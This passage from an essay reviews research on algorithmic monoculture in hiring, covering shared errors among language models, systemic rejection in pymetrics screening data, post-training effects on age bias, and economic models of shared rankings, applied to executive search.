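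They also simulated a market in which every firm fills the same kind of job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms that choose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 firms that all use one model, about three-quarters would get none, since every firm would pick the same quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20%. *Systemic rejection*, in which every institution that considers a person turns that person down, was therefore much less common with several models than with one, but still far more common than with random choice.

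Some of those rejections were surely reasonable. The résumés came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting or finance), so many of the applicants for any one job had probably worked in another field.

### Hard questions or similar models

Models can also match because some questions are easy for all of them. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both get the 60 easy ones right, and on the other 40 each has an even chance of being right, independently of the other. Each is 80% accurate, and from that figure alone one would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68 questions. The actual number will be about 80, because both get the same easy questions right, even though nothing connects the models themselves.

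*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the same two leaderboards, accounting for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. This is a serious challenge to the result of the earlier paper, which Nikhil Garg also co-wrote.

Their second experiment suggests the opposite. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated, because the analysis treated any question they all missed as hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models appeared as they added models from other developers, some of which got those questions right. Similarity can therefore go undetected when all the models analysed are alike, and Jo and colleagues could not tell whether that had happened on HELM. The HuggingFace results were clearer, because models there fell into two clusters that matched who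 had built them and on what, rather than how accurate they were or which subjects they were good at. Some of the agreement therefore did come from shared origins.

Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty separately for every answer option, so a wrong answer that most models choose is recorded as a hard option. It would be recorded the same way even if the models chose it because they had all learned the same misconception from the same data.

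Every model may reject the same candidate because the models share origins, or because the candidate's file is misleading, as when a résumé undersells its owner. Which cause is at work matters less to the candidate, who is shut out everywhere either way, than to an institution that wants to fix the problem. Using a different model helps if the cause is shared origins, but if the file is misleading, the institution needs better information about the person.

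How often every model excludes the same person depends on the task. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models, including leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four wordings of the prompt. They found that the models were similar, but that a person rarely failed with all of them. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's results.

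### Ten models before and after post-training

Unlike these studies, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) separates the effects of a model's original training from those of post-training, the further training its developer does afterwards. It tested ten open models on hiring, each before and after post-training. The models came from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral.

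Each test showed the model a vacancy and two short profiles and asked which person to interview. Each profile listed a name, a job title, a degree, a school with the year of graduation, and a few skills. The researchers generated the profiles from real data on vacancies and careers in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. They then changed one profile to suggest a Black or white person, a man or a woman, and someone aged either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58, which made eight versions. They ran each version 20 times, reversing the order of the candidates in half of the runs in case a model favoured whoever came first. With ten pairs of profiles per occupation, each model made 121,600 choices.

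This design let them split agreement into two parts:

- *Bias correlation* measures whether two models react alike when only the name or graduation year changes.
- *Residual correlation* averages over the eight versions, so that those changes cancel out, and measures whether two models favour the same profiles for other reasons.

For an average pair of models, residual correlation rose by 0.377 with post-training, while bias correlation rose by only 0.092.

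Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person in fewer than half the runs.

| Ten open models, from Bone and colleagues | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates excluded by at least nine models | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest and highest rate among the eight groups | 2.9% to 8.3% | 12.2% to 21.7% |
| Variation in choices explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
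| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

If ten judges each decided by flipping a coin, nine or ten of them would reject a given candidate in 11 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, so 1.07% of candidates would be excluded. The base models excluded about five times as many, and the post-trained models about 16 times as many. Ten judges who always made the same choice would exclude about half of the candidates, because one person in every pair has to lose. The post-trained models excluded far fewer than that.

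Post-training raised exclusion rates for every group, but not equally. The least affected group had a higher exclusion rate after post-training than the most affected group had before it. Age accounted for most of the difference between groups. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. In eight of the ten model families, post-training reduced an older candidate's chance of selection, and the average shift was 3.6 percentage points. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point gap. Shifts on race and gender were smaller, mostly favoured Black and female candidates, and came largely from one or two models.

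When only the graduation year changes, a 55-year-old has the same job title and skills as a 28-year-old. A model (or a recruiter) might take that as a sign of a stalled career, so the age effect may not be simple prejudice. The earlier graduation year could equally suggest more experience, but the models did not favor that interpretation.

### How much of the agreement is good judgement

Most of the rise in exclusion probably comes from models getting better at matching people to jobs. Residual correlation grew about four times as much as bias correlation. Over the same step, qualifications came to explain much more of the models' choices, while race, gender and age explained about as much as before. If one candidate has the skills that the vacancy lists and the other does not, ten competent judges should all choose the first, so all ten can reject the second without any of them making a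 mistake.

The low rate for base models is not much of an advantage either, because several of them barely responded to what the profiles contained, and models that choose almost at random rarely agree in rejecting the same candidate. For the base version of Moonlight, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, qualifications, demographic traits and occupation together explained less than 3% of the variation in its choices. No sensible employer would screen candidates with such a model, so the jump from 5.6% to 17.3% shows where the agreement arises but doesn't predict what happens when institutions adopt AI.

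Still, "better judgement" has a narrow meaning in this experiment. The researchers measured qualifications by how closely the wording of a profile's job title, degree and skills resembled that of the vacancy. The candidates are fictional, so nobody knows which one would have done the job better. A model that follows these measures more closely is better at matching descriptions, which is useful but would also favour people who describe themselves in the employer's terms.

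Most of the variation also remains unexplained, since qualifications accounted for only about a sixth of it after post-training. The residual correlation would include any other preference the models share, such as one for certain universities. It may even include some age bias, because the second profile in each pair kept its own graduation year throughout. If all ten models marked down the second candidate for being 57, this would show up as agreement about the first.

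The good and bad effects of post-training may be closely linked. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, publishes its Olmo model at each stage of post-training. During supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from written examples of good answers, the gap against older candidates doubled from about 5 points to 10. The later stages hardly changed the gap. The weight Olmo gave to qualifications also increased most during supervised fine-tuning. This is only one model, so it does not prove that developers must accept a larger age gap to get a model that gives more weight to qualifications.

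### Whether post-training creates agreement or reveals it

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that much of the likeness between models exists before developers train them on similar example answers. They studied open-ended writing, where models tend to give nearly identical answers to questions that have many good ones. For instance, a model asked for a metaphor about time will usually compare it to a river.

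Researchers fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on other subjects to teach it the format. The model then favoured one image for most topics, although none of those images appeared in the examples. Next, the researchers added one metaphor on each topic. When the added metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image then appeared in between 48% and 92% of the answers. When they added an odd metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it and still compared time to a river about half the time. They had to repeat the sandwich metaphor five to seven times before the model adopted it.

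So fine-tuning strengthened a tendency the model already had far more easily than it created a new one. If judgements about people work the same way, a model's profile of a typical finance chief comes mostly from the text it was first trained on, and developers use much of the same text. A developer who wanted a less conventional profile would have to work at it. That assumption is quite uncertain, because choosing between two candidates is different from writing a metaphor. The finding applies more directly to the role descriptions that many search firms already draft with AI.

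A narrower range of answers can be an improvement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models produce efficient code more often than their training data would suggest, but also write only positive reviews of books that divided readers. A divisive candidate might likewise get a blander summary than the references justify, though nobody seems to have tested this.

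Post-training may also make models behave less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and shows that the gap widened across successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The effects were small on average, and models can become less like people without becoming more like each other. Still, these findings make it less safe to assume that a group of models will disagree in the ways a group of recruiters would.

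### From graduate jobs to senior posts

Bone and colleagues tested models with 14 to 35 billion parameters because they needed a base version of each and had to run everything on a single graphics card. Search firms mostly use much larger commercial models, whose base versions are not public. Since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, the larger models may well agree with each other more, but nobody has run this experiment on them.

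Exclusion rates also depend heavily on how the user puts the question. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, exclusion rates for the different groups rose from under 1% in the base models to between 47% and 55% after post-training. Post-training increased exclusion in both designs, and older candidates again did worse. The 17.3% figure applies only to the set-up that produced it.

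Fifteen of the 76 occupations were management jobs, such as financial manager and construction manager, but none were chief executive, board member or agency head. In one example, the models had to choose a project risk director for the City of Austin from two candidates described by little more than a job title, a degree and five skills each. A real search for a senior post produces references, interviews and years of results. This extra information might make the models agree more, by making the best candidate obvious, or less, by giving them more to weigh differently. The age comparison also applies poorly to senior posts, because most candidates for the top job at a large company would belong to the older group, and the experiment did not compare a 48-year-old with a 57-year-old.

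Shared habits among models may matter more in choosing leaders than in filling graduate jobs. Much of the agreement on graduate jobs probably came from pairs in which one person was clearly the better match. A search firm's longlist of 15 experienced executives has already been cleared of obvious mismatches, and the remaining differences in merit are small and hard to judge. Good judges working independently would often disagree about such a list. If several models still put the same three people at the top, accuracy would explain their agreement less convincingly than it does for graduate jobs.

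## How often the same people are rejected everywhere

Agreement between models harms a candidate most when it gets them rejected everywhere. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from 4.2 million job applications that one vendor's models screened between 2018 and 2022. People who applied for several jobs were rejected for all of them more often than they would have been if each model had decided independently. Nobody has published the same measurement for leadership posts, where it would be much harder to make.

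### From a table of outcomes to a ratio

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each institution. Suppose institutions X, Y and Z each consider the same five people and reject three.

| Person | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | reject | reject | reject |
| B | reject | reject | accept |
| C | reject | accept | reject |
| D | accept | reject | accept |
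| E | accept | accept | reject |

Only A is rejected everywhere, so the observed rate of systemic rejection is one in five, or 20%. Whether that is high depends on the *baseline of independence*, the rate of systemic rejection we would expect if each institution kept its rejection rate but decided independently. Each institution here rejects 60% of people, so the baseline is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The observed rate is about what independent decisions would produce.

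If Y and Z had copied X, A, B and C would have failed everywhere. The observed rate would be 60%, 2.8 times the baseline, although each institution would still reject three people out of five.

For *N* people who all apply to the same *k* institutions:

- Observed rate = number of people whom all *k* institutions reject ÷ *N*
- Baseline = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ, where *r*₁ is the share of people whom the first institution rejects, and so on
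- Ratio = observed rate ÷ baseline

Because people apply to different places, the baseline multiplies the rejection rates of the places each person applied to, then averages the results over everyone. For someone who applied to X, Y and Z, the product is the chance that three strangers, one picked at random from each place's applicants, would all be rejected.

Bommasani and colleagues used this ratio in *Picking on the Same Person* to allow for differences in how often systems fail people. The highest possible ratio depends on how many institutions there are and how strict they are, so ratios from different markets are hard to compare. If each institution rejects 60% of people, the ratio can be at most 2.8 with three institutions and 99 with ten.

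### What the baseline leaves out

The baseline doesn't account for differences in candidate quality. Suppose half the candidates are strong and half are weak, and each of three institutions independently rejects 30% of the strong ones and 90% of the weak ones. Each institution still rejects 60% overall, but all three reject 2.7% of the strong candidates and 72.9% of the weak ones. That is 37.8% of all candidates, or 1.75 times the baseline. The rate is higher because each institution is fairly good at spotting weak candidates, even though the institutions share no model and never consult one another.

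Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that some people should be rejected everywhere, such as someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues defended the simpler baseline. They argued that whether a case is hard depends on who is judging it, so any correction for difficulty would treat one group of people or models as the standard. But Jo and colleagues proved that some set of hidden differences between cases can always make the decisions look independent. The data alone therefore cannot determine how much agreement is excessive. An analyst has to decide beforehand which reasons for agreement are acceptable, and in hiring that means deciding what counts as merit.

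Toups and colleagues used the baseline to test nine commercial systems, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on 11 collections of images, speech and text. On every collection, the share of cases that all the systems got wrong was above the baseline. In one test of spoken commands, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many.

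Improving one system did little for the cases that every system got wrong. On average, only 10% of its gains came from cases that both of its rivals had also missed, although such cases made up 27% of those where it could have improved. Toups and colleagues also compared dermatologists with models that diagnose skin disease from photos, and found that the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'.

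### Four million applications through one vendor

Unlike those systems, the game-based tests sold by pymetrics were used to choose people for jobs. The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues covered 4,197,168 real applications made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. They came from 3,372,132 people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most of the employers were in North America, and about half had annual revenue above $5 billion.

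A pymetrics model gives each application a score between 0 and 1. The study counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers treated these as rejections. That seems reasonable because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read them all, but the researchers could not see what the employers did next. Some clients also preferred finer grades to a yes or no.

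Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The observed rate was above the baseline at every number of applications, and a statistical test ruled out chance as an explanation.

If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people with four applications would have been rejected every time, as would fewer than one in 5,000 of those with ten. The researchers' baseline instead uses the actual rejection rate at each position. It could well be higher than this rough estimate, since some people apply mainly to stricter positions.

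Extra applications also helped less than expected. If each application had an even chance of success and every decision were independent, going from four applications to ten would cut the share of people rejected everywhere by a factor of 64. The actual share fell by a factor of 2.5. That would make sense if a minority of applicants did badly with most of the models.

Very few people applied this often, however, and about 84% of applicants applied just once. The 10% figure represents about 3,600 of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, while the 4% figure represents only about 21 of the 522 who applied to ten.

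Identical models explain little of the excess. Although 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model, very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. Mostly, different models gave similar weight to the same game results, so one poor session could count against a person at every client for most of a year. If poor sessions caused much of the problem, letting people replay the games might help more than giving each employer a different model.

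Job seekers' own behaviour may also have raised the observed rate. People usually stop applying once they find work, so employers will already have turned down many of those with a lot of applications. The effect may be modest, since a recommendation is only the first step towards an offer, but it could produce some excess even if the models were unrelated.

### What happens when people apply more widely

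The researchers also ran a simulation, which avoids this difficulty because they, rather than the job seekers, decided how many models each person faced. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, which produced results for 939 people. Everyone in this group got at least one recommendation, and the least successful person got 52, or about one for every ten models.

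Nobody applies to 495 positions, so the researchers then ran a more realistic test. For each person, they started with the models that had screened that person and added every model that had screened any of the same applicants. They assumed that people who apply for the same job probably have similar interests and constraints. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how many people got no recommendation from any of them.

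The share of people rejected by every model did not fall below 0.1% until each person faced 25 models. If the models had decided independently, ten would have been enough. Several positions may use the same model, so a real applicant might need more than 25 applications just to have a recruiter look at one.

The figure of 25 depends on a few unlucky people, because 0.1% of 939 is about one person. Most applicants would need far fewer attempts. Someone whom one model in ten recommends has roughly a one in three chance of being rejected by all of ten randomly chosen models, and about a 6% chance of being rejected by all of 25. The pymetrics models did not shut anyone out completely, but they made some people's searches much longer, and only someone with many jobs to apply for could make up for that.

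### The same test on 108 companies

To see whether hiring normally works this way, Bommasani and colleagues ran the same test on data from an earlier experiment. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters had sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. About 24% of the applications drew a call, text or email within 30 days.

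Each fictitious application was different, so the new analysis needed a rule for which ones to treat as the same person. Bommasani and colleagues grouped applications with the same name, race, gender, age bracket and a few other matching details, such as whether the applicant had an associate degree. They counted an application as rejected if the employer did not contact the applicant.

| Applications per "person" | Rejected everywhere, if independent | Rejected everywhere, observed |
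|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

These results fit well with the companies deciding independently. If they did, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 69% of the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, suggests that market concentration explains the contrast, and that more people may be shut out as one vendor comes to dominate an industry.

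The two datasets differ in other ways, many of which Bommasani and colleagues point out. Kline and colleagues measured whether an employer contacted the applicant, which happens less often than a pymetrics recommendation. The jobs they studied were all entry-level and in the US, while the pymetrics positions went up to director roles and drew applicants from around the world. Some of the 108 companies probably used screening software too, though from various vendors. The adjustment for rejection rates accounts for the lower rate of contact, but not for the other differences.

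A bigger problem is that the fictitious applicants hardly differed in quality. Kline and colleagues assigned work histories at random, gave every applicant relevant experience, and filled in passing answers where an employer required a personality test. Real applicants take the same strengths and weaknesses to every employer, but the same fictitious "person" had a different address, school and work history at each company. Employers had almost nothing consistent to judge except a name and a few personal details.

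If the 108 companies could all recognise a strong candidate and valued the same qualities, real applicants' outcomes would have been correlated, as in the example of strong and weak candidates above, but this experiment would still have found near independence. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates, by an unknown amount, how much of the pymetrics result comes from having a single vendor. A fairer test would follow the same real people through employers that did not share a screener.

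Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that "there is no causal evidence in our paper." The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked suitable people. Some of the people every model rejected may have been poor candidates for every job they tried. Bana advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the software and see how they do, which would help show whether the models reject suitable people.

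### Race, position by position

The study's findings on race use the "four-fifths rule" and do not depend on the baseline of independence. American regulators apply the rule to one job at a time. A job attracts scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's and the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

Pymetrics passed across all positions combined. Its models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from white people, a ratio of 90%. But many positions failed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each one separately. The table gives the share that still failed after a correction for running hundreds of tests, since some would fail by chance.

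| Applicants | Recommended overall | Positions failing the rule, all jobs | Positions failing the rule, management jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% of 772 | 14.7% of 34 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% of 883 | 0 of 36 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% of 748 | 0 of 38 |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% of 877 | 0 of 39 |

Some of the failing positions were popular, and they received about 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If these applicants had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race and the researchers left out any position where fewer than 30 did.

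The models never received anyone's race or name. Bana told Smith that behaviour in the games was probably standing in for race, though this was a guess. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pump up balloons, and someone close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has always been financially comfortable. The employees whose results were used to train the models may also not have been very diverse.

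The management figure is the closest this study comes to leadership, but it covers only 34 positions. Five of them failed the rule for Black applicants after the correction, compared with nine before it. At the rate for all jobs, three or four would have failed, so there is no real sign that management jobs were worse than others. "Management" here covers managers of all kinds, and the table may leave out other management jobs because about half of the applications were for positions with no recorded occupation.

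For leadership selection, how the problem stayed hidden may matter more than the percentage. A vendor can pass an audit that pools all its clients even if its models disadvantage one group in particular jobs. A search firm that fills a few dozen senior posts a year could easily have the same problem, and no single post would have enough candidates to reveal it.

Bias also varied among positions that used the same vendor. Most pymetrics positions passed the rule for every group. Kline and colleagues found uneven bias in ordinary hiring too. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. When bias is uneven, people rejected by one employer can try a less biased one, if they are able to apply to several.

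### What carries over to leadership

The pymetrics percentages do not apply to executive search. The data end in 2022, before search firms took up language models, and a score from a balloon game has little in common with a judgement about a 25-year career. Bommasani and colleagues caution that their results may not apply even to ordinary résumé screening. They had no data from other vendors, including HireVue, whose algorithms were in use at more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest American federal agencies by May 2023.

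The finding most likely to apply is that customised models can still produce similar outcomes, since search firms that set their own criteria may also share a database of profiles. In the simulation, applying more widely spared nearly everyone from being rejected everywhere, but candidates for senior posts can hardly do that. An accountant can apply for 25 jobs in a month, but a person qualified to run a large hospital group may see only three or four suitable openings in a decade, and boards often fill such posts without inviting applications. For someone with four chances, the relevant comparison is at four applications. Even with independent decisions, many good candidates would not be chosen in any of four searches, because each search picks so few people.

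The ratio itself also works badly when institutions are very selective. In the search described earlier, a client's requirements cut 400 possible candidates to nine. If three boards each chose nine people from the same 400, each would reject 97.75% of them. The share of candidates missing all three lists would be 93.4% if the boards chose independently and 97.75% if they all chose the same nine. The ratio for identical lists would therefore be only 1.05, which looks almost like independence.

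The number of different people who reach a shortlist is much more informative. Independent boards would consider about 26 people between them, while boards with identical lists would consider nine. In both cases, three people fill the three posts. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the general point that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm does not change how many people end up without one.

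Counting the people who are rejected everywhere requires deciding who was in the running. An applicant tracking system has a record of everyone who applied, but a search firm's database may contain millions of people, most of whom would never be suitable. If the count includes all of them, nearly everyone is rejected everywhere under any system. If it includes only the longlist, it leaves out the people the software failed to find, who matter most here. A sensible compromise would be to have independent experts name the plausible candidates for a set of posts, then check how many each screener finds.

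Learning whether the rejected candidates would have done well would be even harder. A company with thousands of applicants can let a random few past its software, as Bana suggests, but no board will appoint a chief executive at random to test its screener. Researchers could at least score the same executive profiles against several boards' criteria and measure the overlap in rejections, repeating each run because language models' outputs can vary between runs. To do this for real searches, they would need the search firms' lists, and Bana says that even ordinary hiring vendors mostly keep their data "under lock and key".

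## What shared rankings do when the number of posts is fixed

If ten companies each need a chief executive, ten people will get the jobs whether or not the companies use the same screener. Sharing a screener can change who gets the jobs, but not how many candidates are left without one. Hedden and Raghavan use this point to answer the worry that, under monoculture, a candidate whom one company rejects will be rejected everywhere. Companies that agree on a ranking cannot all hire the top candidate. The first company hires that person and the next hires the runner-up, so someone the first company rejected can still get a job at another.

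They check this with three candidates and two jobs. There are six ways to rank three people, and any given candidate comes last in two of them, so a shared ranking drawn at random leaves that candidate jobless a third of the time. If each firm draws its own ranking, the candidate is jobless in 12 of the 36 combinations, which is also a third.

The argument depends on the number of jobs staying fixed. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a set mark, using different algorithms would let more people through, but only because the firms would be hiring more people. Interviews are closer to this case than jobs are. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms that shared one model all interviewed the same quarter of applicants, but the firms could not all have hired those same people.

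Two other conditions matter for leadership: institutions have to fill their posts, and nobody can hold more than one. A chief executive's job normally meets both, but a board seat does not meet the second.

### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

Even if the same number of people get jobs, they may not be the best people. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that each candidate has a true value, which is the same for every firm but hidden from all of them. Each of two firms uses either its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm, which makes fewer mistakes. The firms then hire one person each, in random order, taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Candidates accept any offer.

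To see how this can go wrong, suppose two of three candidates would do the job well and the third would do it badly.

| Where the ranking puts the poor candidate | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own evaluator | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| The shared algorithm | 10% | 45% | 45% |

The algorithm is better because it ranks the poor candidate first less often and last more often. Using the algorithm cuts the risk of a bad hire from 20% to 10% for a firm that hires first.

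The firm that hires second is in a different position. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets whoever is second on the list, and 45% of the time that is the poor candidate. With its own evaluator, its risk would be only 36%. The poor candidate is still available 90% of the time, and the evaluator then prefers that person to the remaining good candidate 40% of the time. (That 40% is the 20% of cases in which the evaluator puts the poor candidate first, plus half of the cases in which the poor candidate comes second, because half the time the person above has already gone.)

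Neither firm knows whether it will hire first or second, so each has to average the two risks.

| Chance that a firm hires a good candidate | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 74% | 72% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 82% | 72.5% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then hires a good candidate 72.5% of the time. Without the algorithm, the figure would have been 74%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because each driver sensibly takes it.

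The loss arises because two evaluators assess the candidates twice, while a shared algorithm assesses them only once. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a committee that has two posts to fill and has just hired the first person on its list. It can hire the runner-up, or it can meet again the next day, rank the remaining candidates again and hire whoever comes first. In many cases the new ranking leads to a better second hire on average, even though the committee is no better at judging candidates than it was the day before.

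Their theorem requires two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is better on average than the second person on that list. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to have passed over someone good. When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off.

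The theorem does not cover every such algorithm, and a much better one helps everybody. If the algorithm in the example put the poor candidate first 5% of the time and second 25% of the time, each firm would hire well 85% of the time. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are also small. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the hires fell by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got a value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing a ranking made no difference under one standard way of modelling errors. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm hiring second could do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

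This kind of loss would be hard to notice because it appears only when someone adds up the results of several firms. A search firm that tested the algorithm against its own consultants would correctly find the algorithm more accurate.

Human evaluators are also less independent than in the model. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. If two boards share such biases, the second board's opinion adds less new information, so replacing both boards with one algorithm loses less.

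### How much value firms can lose

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad the loss could get. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) answered the question in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private advice. (Robert Kleinberg co-wrote this paper, and Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 one.) The price of anarchy is the best total result that firms could reach divided by the worst one they might settle into when each looks after itself. A market has settled when no firm could do better by changing its source of advice. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 2, so the people hired in a settled market are worth at least half as much as those hired in the best arrangement.

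The proof starts with the person each firm would have hired in the best arrangement. In the settled market, either a firm that chose earlier has hired that person or the person is still available.

- If the people already taken account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the settled market is worth at least half as much, because it includes all of them.
- Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could have hired someone at least as good, on average, by switching its advice. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be doing that well.

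In the example that comes closest to losing half the value, firms choose between two shared rankings, and neither involves independent judgement. Only two candidates are worth anything, and one is slightly better than the other. The first ranking always puts the better one at the top and orders everyone else at random. The second always puts both near the top. Every firm chooses the first ranking for its chance at the better candidate, and the other good candidate almost certainly goes unhired. The firms would have hired both if they had all used the second ranking, so the loss comes from sharing the wrong ranking.

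Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture in such markets "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". Their bound covers most standard models of ranking errors. It requires that a ranking be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A biased ranking may not meet this condition, and the bound then loosens gradually. If the right order is only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the ratio can reach about 2.6. If rankings can be wrong in any way, the possible loss grows with the number of firms.

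This is less reassuring about leaders than about ordinary hiring. The bound assumes that no hire is worth less than nothing, yet a bad chief executive can do a company far more harm than an empty office would. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when hires can be harmful, sharing an algorithm can turn a positive total value into a negative one. The bound also assumes that each firm chooses its advice with its own results in mind, but a board that does not know which model its search firm uses cannot switch to another. A guarantee of half the possible value also allows a large loss, although the losses calculated so far are far smaller.

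### Many firms and many candidates

Independent judgement has a small advantage when there are only two or three firms, but *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows that the advantage can grow very large when there are many. In the paper's model, each firm estimates an applicant's true value with some random error. All firms share the same error under monoculture, while each firm's error is independent under polyculture. There are more applicants than jobs. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimated value is above its cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle at levels where every job is filled and no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to the matches they have.

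| Peng and Garg's results | Shared ranking | Independent rankings | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a job | Same number | Same number | Fixed number of jobs, all filled, one per person |
| Quality of those hired | Errors remain however many firms there are | Approaches the best possible as firms multiply | Firms value the same people; errors are independent and rarely extreme |
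| Getting a preferred job | Everyone hired gets their first choice | Many get a lower choice | Applicants' preferences are random; both systems are equally accurate |
| Applying to more firms | No advantage | Better odds of a job | Applicants apply to the firms they like most |

The first result holds because firms can set a lower cutoff when they share a score. When each firm judges independently, an applicant has many chances to be overrated, so firms need a higher cutoff to avoid hiring too many people. A shared score gives each applicant only one such chance.

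The result on quality is more surprising, because the firms don't tell each other what they know. It holds because an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly. Suppose two applicants have true values of 60 and 50, and every score is off by up to 20 points in either direction, with all errors equally likely. On a single score, the weaker applicant comes out ahead 28% of the time. The weaker applicant can never score above 70, but if 25 firms score independently, the chance that the stronger one never does is less than one in a thousand. If the firms share one score, the weaker applicant still comes out ahead 28% of the time, however many firms there are.

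But few people are in the running for 25 top jobs. If only three boards assess the same two people, the weaker candidate's best score is still higher than the stronger candidate's 17.5% of the time. That is better than 28%, but most of the benefit of a large market is lost.

The result also depends on the kind of mistakes that firms make. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that it reverses when very large errors are common enough. In a big market, almost any applicant can then find a firm that greatly overrates them, so their best score is mostly luck. As the number of firms grows, firms that judge independently end up filling their jobs at random. Nobody has measured which kind of error boards make, but a recommendation from a director's old friend could well produce an occasional large overestimate.

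Applicants who succeed are better off under monoculture, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all of them, and they can choose among all the offers. Hedden and Raghavan add that these applicants might use the offers to bargain for higher pay. Strong applicants are more likely to get the job they want most, but some are also more likely to get no offer, since one unlucky score counts at every firm.

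The last row of the table shows an advantage of monoculture. Under polyculture, each extra application is a fresh chance, which helps people who can make many. Peng and Garg point out that American students who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Candidates for senior posts gain a similar advantage from contacts who can introduce them to several boards. If all the boards relied on one ranking, those extra introductions would help much less.

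Peng and Garg tested their results in simulations with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, in which many applicants wanted the same jobs. The two systems differed in the same direction as in their model. The model does not cover the possibility that a shared algorithm spreads a bias against some group.

### When only some candidates get a second opinion

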